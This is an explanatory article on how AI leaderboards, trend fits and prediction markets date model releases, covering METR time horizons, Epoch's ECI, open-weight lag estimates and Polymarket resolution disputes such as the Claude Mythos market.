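Some leaderboards don't need dates. ARC Prize's main chart plots each model's score against its cost per task, so labeling the model version correctly matters more than dating it. For example, the chart has separate entries for o3-preview and the released o3.

The company Artificial Analysis tests models, combines the results into its Intelligence Index, and ranks the models by score. It often adds the reasoning setting to a model's name, as in "GPT-5.4 (xhigh)". Like METR, it ranks previews alongside finished models. According to R&D World, GPT-5.4 (xhigh) shared first place in April 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was still a preview.

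Anyone who plots scores from such a leaderboard over time needs each model's release date. The test date is a poor substitute because developers sometimes give testers early access. For example, Artificial Analysis evaluated Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 before its launch, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is hard to date under any of these rules. It has a clear announcement date and several users outside the company, but it never had a general release.

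| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic deploys an early version internally |
| March | METR evaluates an early version |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives selected organisations access |
| 8 May | METR adds "Claude Mythos Preview (early)" to its chart |
| June | Anthropic releases a related model, Claude Fable 5, to customers |

The February date appears in *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of third-party notes on the model's system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April and describes the model as the company's most capable so far. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic chose a restricted programme, Project Glasswing, over a general release partly because the model was so good at turning software flaws into working attacks.

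METR says its chart covers "public" models, yet it included Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't use. It seems to count a publicly announced model as public. Under the definition in its paper, Mythos Preview should be dated 7 April. The 8 May entry in the list of updates records only when METR added the point, so anyone reproducing the chart should take the plotted date from METR's data files. METR also tested an early version from before the announcement, so unless Anthropic released exactly that snapshot to its partners, the score and the date belong to slightly different models.

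Mythos Preview's date may not affect METR's trend line. On 8 May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding agents, reports that METR excludes models above 16 hours when fitting the line. If Mythos Preview is above that limit, it appears on the chart but doesn't affect the line.

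Epoch's date field allows three kinds of event, including an announcement, so 7 April would be a valid entry for Mythos Preview. But Epoch doesn't appear to have counted the model as a record-setter on the main ECI. When Claude Fable 5 reached 161 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, ProPakistani reported Epoch's statement that Anthropic had taken the lead for the first time in over a year. That would be false if Mythos Preview had set a record in April. Either Epoch had no general score for Mythos Preview or the score was too low. The first is much more likely, because Anthropic described the model as a "striking leap" and outsiders had little chance to run ordinary benchmarks on it.

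Mythos Preview is missing from the record list on one Epoch AI scale, but Epoch judged it a major advance at developing exploits, using a separate cybersecurity index built from about fifteen benchmarks. Anthropic keeps its own internal version of the ECI, and corrected the system card on 8 April to distinguish that version from the public leaderboard. An ECI score quoted for Mythos Preview in April may therefore come from Anthropic's version.

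Analysts who include Mythos Preview can easily mix two kinds of date. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on a forecasting blog, estimates that time horizons doubled about 2.9 times in the two months between the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and the announcement of Mythos Preview. Paying customers could use Opus 4.6 when it was released, but only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview when it was announced. A fair comparison would use the same stage for both. Using the date of first internal use would be consistent, but Anthropic's staff must have had Opus 4.6 before its release too, so the starting date would also move earlier. Dates of first public access can't be compared because Mythos Preview doesn't have one.

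Fable 5's June release date shouldn't fill that gap, because Fable 5 is a different model. Anthropic also didn't release Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5's stronger sibling, to the public, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives this as the reason outsiders couldn't evaluate Mythos 5 independently.

### The "Frontier Lag" audit

Researchers who study other people's evaluations need to know when each model came out and when each team tested it. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, first posted in May 2026) measured how far the models in academic papers were behind the best available. It defines the frontier as the model with the highest ECI score among those "publicly or commercially available" when the team ran its tests.

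"Commercially available" could cover a model sold only to approved partners, but Gringras and Salahshoor name GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the models researchers were working with in May 2026, and leave out Mythos Preview. They evidently don't require general availability, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was a preview. They take their release dates from Epoch's database, so they repeat any errors in it.

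Only 18.4% of the papers available to the audit in full gave a date for the tests. For the rest, the audit subtracts 180 days from the publication date, or uses the tested model's release date if that is later. For example, if a paper published on 1 March 2026 tests a model released on 1 November 2025, subtracting 180 days gives 2 September 2025. That is before the model's release, so the audit uses 1 November.

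A wrong guess about the test date can change the gap a lot. Suppose another paper from 1 March 2026 reports a test of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has 128.3 points in Epoch's December 2025 table. The audit's method would date the test to 2 September 2025, when GPT-5 led with 150.0, giving a gap of 21.7 points. If the team actually ran the test in January 2025, when o1 led with 142.3, the gap would be 14.0.

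Gringras and Salahshoor tried delays of 0, 90, 270 and 365 days, as well as a typical delay for each field. In a separate analysis of 746 papers that stated a test date and used a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.5 points, compared with 10.5 across all 12,668 papers in the main analysis. In both analyses, papers tested models behind the frontier, but how far behind is much less certain. Teams that report their test dates may be more careful to choose recent models, so the assumed dates may not explain the whole difference.

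### The rules compared

| Dataset | Event dated | Previews | Restricted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's database and ECI | Publication, announcement or release | Included, but sometimes dated by a later stage | Some included, with a separate access label; Mythos Preview apparently set no record on the main ECI |
| METR's time horizons | First public announcement, according to its paper | Included without waiting for GA | Mythos Preview included, in an early version |
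| ARC Prize's main chart | None; plots score against cost | o3-preview listed separately from the released o3 | o3-preview included, although the public never had access |
| Artificial Analysis's ranking | None; orders models by score | Included alongside finished models | Mythos Preview absent from the top places reported in April 2026 |
| *Frontier Lag* | Public or commercial availability, with release dates from Epoch | Included once customers can use them | Mythos Preview not named among the leading models of May 2026 |

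## How much does a wrong date change a measured trend or gap?

A wrong date for one model hardly changes a trend fitted to several years of models, but it can change a trend fitted to a single year by half. Gaps between groups are more sensitive to wrong dates. If a report claims that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones, that gap is a difference between dates, and an error in either date can change it by the same amount.

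### The fitted line

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) gives the straight-line fit behind METR's doubling time and lists the dates of the record-setting models used in it.

Let *t* be a model's date, counted in days from any fixed starting day, and let *y* be the base-2 logarithm of its time horizon in minutes. A horizon of 60 minutes gives *y* = 5.91 and one of 120 minutes gives *y* = 6.91, so every doubling adds exactly 1. The line is

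*y* = *a* + *b* × *t*.

The slope *b* is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/*b*. A slope of 0.008, for example, means a doubling every 125 days.

The usual method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance to the points. Its slope is

*b* = Cov(*t*, *y*) / Var(*t*).

Var(*t*), the variance, is the average squared distance of the dates from their mean. Cov(*t*, *y*), the covariance, is the average product of each model's distance from the mean date and its distance from the mean *y*. The dates affect both the top and the bottom of this fraction, so it isn't always obvious which way an error will push the slope.

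### What different date errors do to the slope

If a dataset dates every model 30 days late, the mean date is also 30 days late, so each model's distance from the mean stays the same, and so does the slope *b*. The line moves 30 days to the right. Forecasts are still slightly off, because the line reaches any given horizon 30 days late. If the doubling time is 120 days, the line is a quarter of a doubling, or about 16%, too low on any given day.

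Some disagreements between datasets don't change the measured trend. For example, if every laboratory announced its models two months after first using them internally, charts by announcement date and by internal-use date would have the same doubling time.

Random errors are worse because they flatten the trend line. We can write the recorded date as *t* + *u*, where *t* is the true date and *u* is the error, and assume that the errors are unrelated to the true dates and to the horizons.

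1. The errors spread the dates out. The variance of the recorded dates is Var(*t*) + Var(*u*).
2. The errors don't change the covariance on average, because they have nothing to do with *y*. It is still Cov(*t*, *y*).
3. Dividing the second by the first gives the true slope multiplied by Var(*t*) / (Var(*t*) + Var(*u*)).

That factor is always below 1, so the measured doubling time is too long. Suppose the true dates have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 100 days and the errors have a standard deviation of 30 days. The factor is 10,000 / 10,900, or 0.92, and a true doubling time of 120 days is measured as 131 days. In a longer series, where the true dates have a standard deviation of 300 days, the same errors give a factor of 0.99 and a measured doubling time of 121 days.

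The filled-in dates in Epoch AI's database don't flatten the slope as ordinary random errors do. When Epoch knows only the month, it enters the 15th, so the true date is the recorded date plus an error that averages roughly zero. Substituting this into the line gives *y* = *a* + *b* × (recorded date) + *b* × (error). The last term adds scatter around the line without changing its slope. Statisticians call this Berkson error. Copying mistakes and a careless mix of preview and GA dates are closer to ordinary random error, which does flatten the slope.

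A lag that grows over time makes measured progress look slower than it is. If the recorded date is *c* days late for a model at *t* = 0, and the delay grows by *g* days per day, the recorded date is *c* + (1 + *g*) × *t*. The same rise in *y* takes (1 + *g*) times as many recorded days, so the slope is *b* / (1 + *g*) and the doubling time is (1 + *g*) times as long. For example, if the delay between finishing a model and releasing it grows from one month to three over two years, *g* is about 60/730, or 0.08. Capabilities that double every 120 days inside the laboratories would then appear to double every 130 days in public.

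Neither of these doubling times is wrong. One describes what laboratories had built and the other what customers could use.

A shrinking lag makes the doubling time look shorter, and an analyst can create one by accident. Suppose the analyst dates the first model in a series by its GA date, 84 days after the public could first use it (the gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro). The lag then shrinks steadily to zero for a model released a year later, which is dated by its true first day. In that case *g* is −84/365, or −0.23, and a real doubling time of 120 days appears to be 92 days.

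A duplicate entry for a promoted model usually flattens a trend line fitted to all models, because the extra point tends to fall below the line and toward the right of the chart. A duplicate among the oldest models can instead make the line steeper by pulling down its left end. The duplicate doesn't affect a fit to record-setting models, because it only matches the original entry's score and so can't set a new record.

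Many analysts fit the trend only to models that were the best available at release. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI method, does this. It protects the trend from duplicates only if a model's preview and finished version have the same score. If someone tests them separately, the second score could be higher by chance and create a false record. Epoch AI now avoids this in at least one case, by giving the June preview and the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro the same score in a 2026 table.

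### Moving one date by four months

The released o3 is a good test case because it is easy to mistakenly plot it at the December 2024 announcement date. METR published new time horizons in January 2026, after enlarging its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The table has five models from 2025 and the original GPT-4.

| Model | Date | Time horizon | Base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.81 |
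| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 minutes | 5.91 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 minutes | 6.92 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 101 minutes | 6.66 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 minutes | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 minutes | 8.32 |

The fits below are illustrations based on a handful of points. METR's own fit uses more models and gives a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January values are no longer its best estimates.

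For the five 2025 models, the squared distances from the mean date add up to 45,470 and the products of the two distances add up to 385.7. The slope is 385.7 / 45,470, or 0.00848 doublings per day, so the doubling time is 118 days.

Moving only o3 to 20 December 2024 raises the sum of products slightly, to 408.0, but raises the sum of squares to 71,397, so the doubling time becomes 175 days. Most of the change comes from the sum of squares, the denominator, because o3 moves from near the middle of the series to its earliest point, 66 days before Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The line therefore starts much higher and rises more slowly.

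| Models in the fit | Doubling time with o3 in April 2025 | With o3 in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Five models of 2025 | 117.9 days | 175.0 days |
| The same five and GPT-4 | 152.5 days | 154.1 days |
| Record-setting models of 2025 | 120.3 days | 246.8 days |
| The same record-setters and GPT-4 | 151.1 days | 149.4 days |

The horizon grows about 8.5-fold in a year if it doubles every 118 days, but just over fourfold if it doubles every 175 days. One wrong date could therefore halve a one-year forecast if the forecaster used only those five models.

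Adding GPT-4 nearly removes the problem. It is almost two years older than the other models and has a far shorter horizon, so it holds the left end of the line in place, and moving a date near the right end by four months barely changes the slope.

The short series is even more sensitive to a wrong date when the fit includes only record-setting models. With the correct dates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each set a record. If o3 is dated to December, Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes after a better model and no longer sets a record. That leaves three points and a doubling time of 247 days. With GPT-4 in the fit, dropping Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes the line very slightly steeper instead.

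Smaller errors matter less, and their effect depends on which model has the wrong date. The next table shows the doubling time when each model in turn is dated 30 days late.

| Model dated 30 days late | Five models of 2025 | With GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 117.9 days | 152.5 days |
| GPT-4 | – | 147.3 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 112.4 days | 153.4 days |
| o3 | 111.5 days | 153.0 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 119.6 days | 153.8 days |
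| GPT-5 | 121.4 days | 153.7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 131.9 days | 154.7 days |

In the short series, the newest model's date matters most. That model is also the most likely to have an unsettled date, for example while it is still in preview or open only to partners. In the longer series, GPT-4 has the most influence because it is so far from the others, but its date isn't in doubt.

Duplicate entries have effects of a similar size. Entering GPT-5 a second time, 60 days after its real date, lengthens the five-model doubling time from 118 to 125 days. Doing the same with Claude Opus 4.5 lengthens it to 140 days. The doubling time fitted to record-setting models stays at 120 days in both cases.

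### An objection from 2025

In May 2025, a few weeks after METR measured the released o3, a critic used o3's date to argue that such trends are arbitrary. The critic imagined that METR's method had existed in December 2024 and that OpenAI had let METR test o3 then, four months sooner. The critic dated o1, with a horizon of about 40 minutes, to 12 September 2024 and o3, with a horizon of about 90 minutes, to 19 December 2024. On those dates, the horizon grew by a factor of 2.25 in 98 days, which is a doubling every 84 days.

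At that rate, the best public model in early May should have had a horizon of about 4.6 hours, and there was no sign of such a model. Progress would have looked badly behind schedule in the imagined history, whereas in reality o3 came out in April and looked well ahead of METR's seven-month doubling time. The models were the same in both cases, so whether AI seemed to be speeding up or slowing down depended on when one company happened to allow a test.

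The calculation itself seems to contain a date error. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September, but the 40-minute score almost certainly belongs to the full o1, which Ge and colleagues list as 5 December. With that date, the horizon would have grown by a factor of 2.25 in two weeks, doubling every 12 days. That rate is implausibly fast, which is a good reason not to draw a trend through two points.

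People who replied made much the same point. One accepted that release timing varies but thought the variation too small to matter over several releases, and added that nobody should expect the trend to predict events to within six months anyway. Another, who had worked on METR's fit, listed other chance factors that can shift a single point by a couple of months or a factor of two. A model might suit METR's tasks unusually well or work badly with its software, or a company might release a slightly better model just before a rival releases a much better one. These factors tend to average out over many models.

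Another reply was that the model OpenAI had shown in December differed from the o3 that METR tested. This undermines the thought experiment more directly, because nobody knows what horizon METR would have measured in December.

The critic still objected that the models from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet had fallen almost exactly on METR's line, while the first new record-setter after METR published the trend had missed it. One would expect this if the line fitted the old data too closely. After more calculations, the critic partly withdrew the argument. o3 was less of an outlier than it had seemed, and was roughly on trend if one left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. Without those two models, the doubling time was about 130 days.

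METR's January 2026 estimate for models since 2023 is 131 days, close to that figure. The match is partly luck, because the tasks and many of the models are different.

I think the critic was right about short trends and wrong about long ones. Release timing is partly arbitrary, and we can treat that part as a random error in the date an ability first existed. If the error has a standard deviation of 60 days, the formula for random errors changes a doubling time of 118 days to about 165 days in a series as short as the five models above. With GPT-4 included, the doubling time changes only from 152.5 days to about 158.

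### Date errors and METR's other uncertainties

On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every *T* days, so getting a model's release date wrong by *d* days is equivalent to getting its horizon wrong by a factor of 2^(*d*/*T*). At METR's doubling time of 131 days, a two-week date error is equivalent to a horizon error of 8%, a one-month error to 17%, and the 117 days between the two o3 dates to 86%.

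The conversion also works in reverse, so one can express METR's other uncertainties in days. METR estimated their size in March 2026, when it corrected its method because a term in the calculation had made the curves of success rate against task length slightly too shallow.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% time horizon, according to METR | Equivalent date error |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of 2 in either direction | About 131 days |
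| Leaving out public tasks, for Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% lower | About 97 days |
| Choice of success curve, for recent models | Up to 35% lower | Up to about 81 days |
| Noise in the human task times, for the best models | Perhaps 30% lower, possibly 0% to 60% | About 67 days, possibly 0 to 173 |
| The mistake corrected in March 2026 | Up to 20% lower for recent models | Up to about 42 days |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | About 20 to 31 days |

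The 13 days between Gemini 4 Argon's announcement and its public access are small compared with every entry in the last column. The 84 days between Gemini 2.5 Pro's first public access and its general availability date are as large as several of those entries. A date error as large as o3's is nearly the size of one side of METR's usual confidence interval.

Some of these uncertainties don't change a trend's slope. If a different success curve lowered every model's horizon by 35%, the whole line would move down, just as delaying every release date equally would move it sideways. But most of the effects in the table fall mainly on the newest models, so they change the slope. In the five-model example, cutting only Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% lengthens the doubling time from 118 to 136 days, slightly more than dating that model a month late does.

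In a long series, the choice of tasks and starting year affects the doubling time more than any plausible date error. METR's new tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161. Starting in 2024 shortened it to 89 days, and starting in 2019, with METR's older estimates for the earliest models, lengthened it to 196. In the six-point example above, misplacing o3 by four months changed the doubling time by less than two days.

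The shape of the curve is another choice. Ge and colleagues used the same dates but fitted an S-shaped curve, which levels off, to METR's data up to November 2025. They found that growth had already begun to slow on 6 June 2025. They called this a plausible alternative, not a forecast, and later results haven't matched it. A curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the point where growth begins to slow. The models METR dated around June 2025 had horizons of roughly 100 minutes, so the curve should level off near 200 minutes. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours. METR's task set had changed by then, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

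Dates matter even less for the ECI. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so an error of one month corresponds to about 1.2 points. Epoch's tables date the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to both 25 and 31 March. That six-day difference corresponds to about 0.2 points, while the uncertainty interval for the model's score is nearly 5 points wide.

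Ho and colleagues give an earlier trend, on a different scale, of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Random date errors would need a standard deviation of about 150 days to flatten a slope from 0.55 to 0.45 in a series spread evenly over three years. No serious dataset has date errors that large for well-known models.

### The gap between open-weight and closed models

A gap is more sensitive to a wrong date than a trend is because it may depend on only two models. The simplest version, given in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), is *D* − *T*, where *D* is the date an open-weight model comes out and *T* is the earliest date on which a closed model was at least as good. Dating the open model 20 days late makes the gap 20 days too long, and dating the closed model 20 days late makes it 20 days too short. Equal errors cancel, as they do for a slope,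 but no other models reduce the effect of an error in just one of the dates.

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate is less affected by a wrong date because it is an average. Epoch found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) credits the work to Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards.

1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far.
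2. Recalculate all the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, to see how much they vary by chance.
3. Find the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The open model counts as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the resamples.
4. Count the days since that date, and average over the whole period.

The 5% rule favors open models. Epoch reports that the gap would be six months if an open model had to have the higher score. That figure fits the rest of Epoch's data better, because the average difference in score was 8 points, which corresponds to nearly seven months at 14 points a year.

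Epoch treats release dates as exact, writing that they "are observed without uncertainty". That is reasonable for most of its models, but the table behind the estimate lists two dates for some, such as o3, which has a version release date of 16 April 2025 and a publication date of 20 December 2024. Epoch's frontier chart uses the April date, and the gap calculation presumably does too.

Dating o3 to December would have made a modest difference. On the stricter rule, the best open-weight model at the start of 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2, only matched the closed frontier as it stood just before o3, so moving o3 to December would lengthen the gap by 117 days. That would apply for the 26 days before a better open model, Kimi K2.5, came out. Averaged over the 148 days of the study, it adds 26 × 117 / 148, or about three weeks. Epoch's choice of rule makes a larger difference, of two months.

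### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its open-weight model V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. On 13 August, it announced what it called the GA (general availability) release in a post that began "We're launching DeepSeek-V4-Pro today!" (DeepSeek, 2026). The two dates are 111 days apart.

The model itself had changed, so this was not a promotion. On DeepSWE, a test of real software engineering problems, the August version scored 62.7 and the preview 12.8, according to Qazinform's *DeepSeek rolls out V4 Pro with advanced AI agents*. The scores are DeepSeek's own, but independent tests also suggest that the preview was unusually weak. Reuters' *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's cheaper V4 Flash had beaten the preview in several of those tests.

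The two versions need separate entries but are easy to confuse. DeepSeek called the new version DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 but kept the same model name in the API (杨, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro 正式版上线*).

Mixing up the April and August versions would greatly change a gap measured from one model. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the April version and put it about 8 months behind the frontier. Using the August date with that result would give a gap of nearly 12 months. Plotting the August version's scores in April would instead make DeepSeek look almost four months quicker than it was.

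The effect on Epoch's average would be much smaller. Suppose V4 Pro had matched a closed model 60 days newer than any that an open model had matched before. If Epoch dated V4 Pro to 24 April, the gap would be 60 days shorter on each of the last 35 days of the study, which would lower the average by 35 × 60 / 148, or about two weeks. If Epoch dated it to 13 August, the model would fall outside the study and not affect the average.

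Neither date affected the four-month figure. Epoch's table dates V4 Pro to 24 April in both columns but gives it no ECI score, so it can't count as the best open-weight model on any day. It might not have led even with a score. CAISI's 8-month gap in April 2026 would put V4 Pro level with the frontier of August 2025, when GPT-5 led with 150.0 on Epoch's scale, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 had already reached 151.6 on 20 April. This is only weak evidence, because CAISI used different benchmarks.

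### Closed models that the public can't use

Adding a restricted model such as Claude Mythos Preview to the closed side wouldn't immediately lengthen the open-weight lag on Epoch's method. The lag depends on the newest closed model that open models have caught up with, which in April 2026 was a 2025 model far less capable than Mythos Preview.

The gap in points does change immediately. For example, if Mythos Preview had scored one point more than GPT-5.5 Pro, counting it from its announcement on 7 April would have raised the average gap of 8 points by about half a point.

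Mythos Preview's date would affect the lag in months only once open models reached its level. Suppose Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5 have the same score, and an open-weight model matches it in December 2026. The lag is about eight months counted from Mythos Preview's announcement, or about six counted from Fable 5's release in June. The eight-month figure is the better measure of how far open developers are behind what Anthropic has built, while the six-month figure better measures how long the public waits for an open equivalent of something it could already buy.

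Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low, partly because laboratories don't always release their best models. CAISI says more explicitly that it compares only publicly released models.

Published estimates differ by more than most date errors could explain.

| Estimate | Gap |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open-weight models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
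| Epoch AI, open-weight models on cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro preview | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

The choice of benchmark explains a good part of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap about four months longer on eight private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, than on nine public ones. Epoch AI also thinks open-weight models do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers try harder to raise scores on public ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the longer cybersecurity lag. The best open-weight model in that comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

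The last row, from Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries, measures something slightly different, because not every Chinese model is open-weight. Its range of 4 to 14 months shows how much a gap can depend on the day it is measured. The gap grows by a day every day until a new model comes out, then drops suddenly, so a measurement from a single day can differ greatly from a yearly average, even if every release date is right.

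## How do forecasts and prediction markets decide whether a model has been released?

Suppose that on 29 September 2026 a forecaster had said that Google was 90% likely to release Gemini 4 Argon by 5 October. Google announced the model the next day, but customers didn't get access until 13 October. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect score is 0. This forecast would score 0.01 if an announcement counts as a release and 0.81 if only public access counts. Nobody can grade it fairly unless the forecaster wrote down beforehand what "release" meant.

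Prediction markets need written definitions even more, because people have money at stake. Polymarket has the most detailed rules on AI releases. Its traders buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 74 cents implies a probability of about 74%. If users dispute a result, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on it.

Two platforms can settle the same question differently, even when millions of people watched the event. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, traders bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at half-time. She danced and mouthed lyrics but had no microphone. The law firm Steptoe recounts that Polymarket settled its market as Yes, while Kalshi paid Yes holders 26 cents and No holders 74 cents. Kalshi's rules had excluded dancing without singing. Steptoe advises platforms to define their terms, name their sources and test the wording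 on edge cases before trading begins.

### Polymarket's rules, clause by clause

In 2025, traders bet $16.4 million on when Google would release Gemini 3.0. According to Accrue's *Gemini 3.0 released by...?*, a copy of the market's page, the model had to be "publicly accessible, including via open beta or open rolling waitlist signups". Under this rule, a publicly accessible preview counts as a release. Google opened Gemini 3 Pro as a preview on 18 November 2025 and never made it generally available, so a rule that required general availability would never have counted it as released.

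The clause is less helpful on waiting lists. Someone who has just joined an open list can't use the model yet, so a release could count before the first public access date. GPT-3 would have been a hard case because it had a long waiting list.

Another clause excludes "a closed beta or any form of private access". Without it, Argon's two weeks with Google's approved security partners might have counted as a release. The same ambiguity arose in November 2025 when Polymarket opened its own US platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether the platform was now "live", according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025).

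Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of past rulings with no named author, treats paid access as public if anyone can buy it, and also accepts access in a single region. For example, subscribers to X's Premium+ plan in Japan could use xAI's Grok 4 shortly before xAI announced the model, and the archive counts this as a public launch.

That ruling is hard to reconcile with the 2025 Gemini rules, which also required Google to announce the release publicly. Polymarket's 2026 markets also count a model as released if the company makes it accessible to the public and labels it on the company's official website, even without an announcement. This covers models that customers can use before the company announces them. For Grok 4, the order of access and announcement made no difference to a market with a September deadline, since xAI announced the model in July, but it could decide a bet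 on the exact day.

Polymarket also excludes labelling errors, placeholder text and version names for models that the public can't use. People who look for unreleased models often find these names, such as `gemini-3-pro-preview-11-2025`, which appeared in Google's code before the launch. Under this clause, a trader can't claim a win with a screenshot of such a name.

Markets differ on whether moving a model from preview to general availability (GA) counts as a release. Orrery's *Will Gemini 3.2 be released on May 22?* (2026), an archived copy of a Polymarket page, excludes "a GA promotion of an already-existing Preview model", such as Gemini 3.1 moving to GA. But ClearMarket's *Will a new Gemini flagship be released by May 22, 2026?* reproduces the rules of another Polymarket question from the same weeks, which do count Gemini 3.1 moving to GA. If Google had done only that on 20 May, the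 flagship market would have resolved Yes and the Gemini 3.2 market would not.

On 3 June 2026, traders put the chance of a new Gemini flagship by the end of the month at 80%. Sundar Pichai had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but the 80% also included the chance of a promotion, so it can't be read as the probability of 3.5 Pro arriving.

### Which model counts?

A company can also release a model under an unexpected name or number. The Gemini 3.2 rules cover any "direct successor to Gemini 3.1" and give Gemini 3.3 and 3.4 as examples, but Google skipped those numbers and released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. Whether 3.5 is a direct successor to 3.1 is debatable. The market for 22 May resolved No, according to Orrery, but that doesn't settle the question, because each market covered a single day and a release on 19 May wouldn't have counted either way.

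Polymarket defined the model more carefully in its market on OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI first disclosed on 1 August 2026 without a version number. *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) required the model either to have "Astra" in its name or to be confirmed by OpenAI or a consensus of credible reports as the model OpenAI had disclosed. A GPT-6 that met neither condition wouldn't have counted.

When OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September, Polymarket opened a market on its successor. The market, *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026), excludes GPT-6 Astra itself, "including any rollout, promotion, Pro or Fast mode, or snapshot of it", so most changes that could make an existing model look new don't count. The rules also exclude successors to GPT-5.6 Sol, so GPT-6.1 Sol didn't count when OpenAI launched it on 29 September, even though its version number was high enough. GPT-6.2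 Astra, released on 17 November, meets both the name and number requirements. It missed the market's October deadline but met the December one.

### Deadlines and late evidence

Polymarket uses US Eastern Time (ET), and its deadline is usually 11:59 p.m. California is three hours behind, so Polymarket counts a model released there at 9:30 p.m. on 31 May as released on 1 June.

In the play-money question *On what DAY will Gemini 3 be released?*, the pseudonymous forecaster Bayesian (2025) chose to cancel all bets if the release date differed between Eastern and Pacific time. Bayesian also counted a model as released if it was available to "some members of the general public", provided they weren't only private testers. A gradual rollout can therefore count from its first day, whereas Polymarket's "general public" leaves room for argument about how many people must have access.

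A market can set a deadline for an event without settling when the evidence has to appear. On 1 June 2026, the company Strategy disclosed that it had sold bitcoin during the previous week. Some traders had bet that it would sell by 31 May, and others rushed to make the same bet after the news. Polymarket then explained in a note that the disclosure had come too late to count. According to Mint's *How a student's surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero*, 1,838 accounts had bet $3.8 million on a sale. Experienced traders defended the decision, because a market that accepts late information might never close.

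The same problem could easily arise with an AI model, because changelog entries can appear late. A model that became available on 31 May might have no official record until 2 June.

Polymarket handled deadlines better in a market on whether a large earthquake would occur before August 2025. Polymarket Guide describes one deadline for the earthquake and a later one, 7 August, for its appearance on the official list. A question about a model can likewise set one deadline for the release and a later one for confirming it.

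### The dispute over Claude Mythos

Polymarket's market on Claude Mythos shows that it can be obvious that a model has been released but unclear which model it is. The market opened on 27 March 2026, after a leak revealed that Anthropic was testing an unusually capable model. The original rules, as shown in a May copy of Polymarket (2026), required Anthropic to release to the general public either "Claude Mythos" or a model confirmed to be the one in the leak.

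Claude Mythos Preview had the right name but didn't count, because only selected organisations could use it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, but under a different name.

Polymarket added a clause that day to count any model that had "Mythos" in its official name or that Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class". Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull'arrivo di Claude Mythos*, an Italian report from the next day, says the change angered traders who had bet on other dates, and who objected that Fable 5 was much more limited than the model in the leak. Trading had reached nearly $3 million. The market for 9 June resolved Yes, as Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* records.

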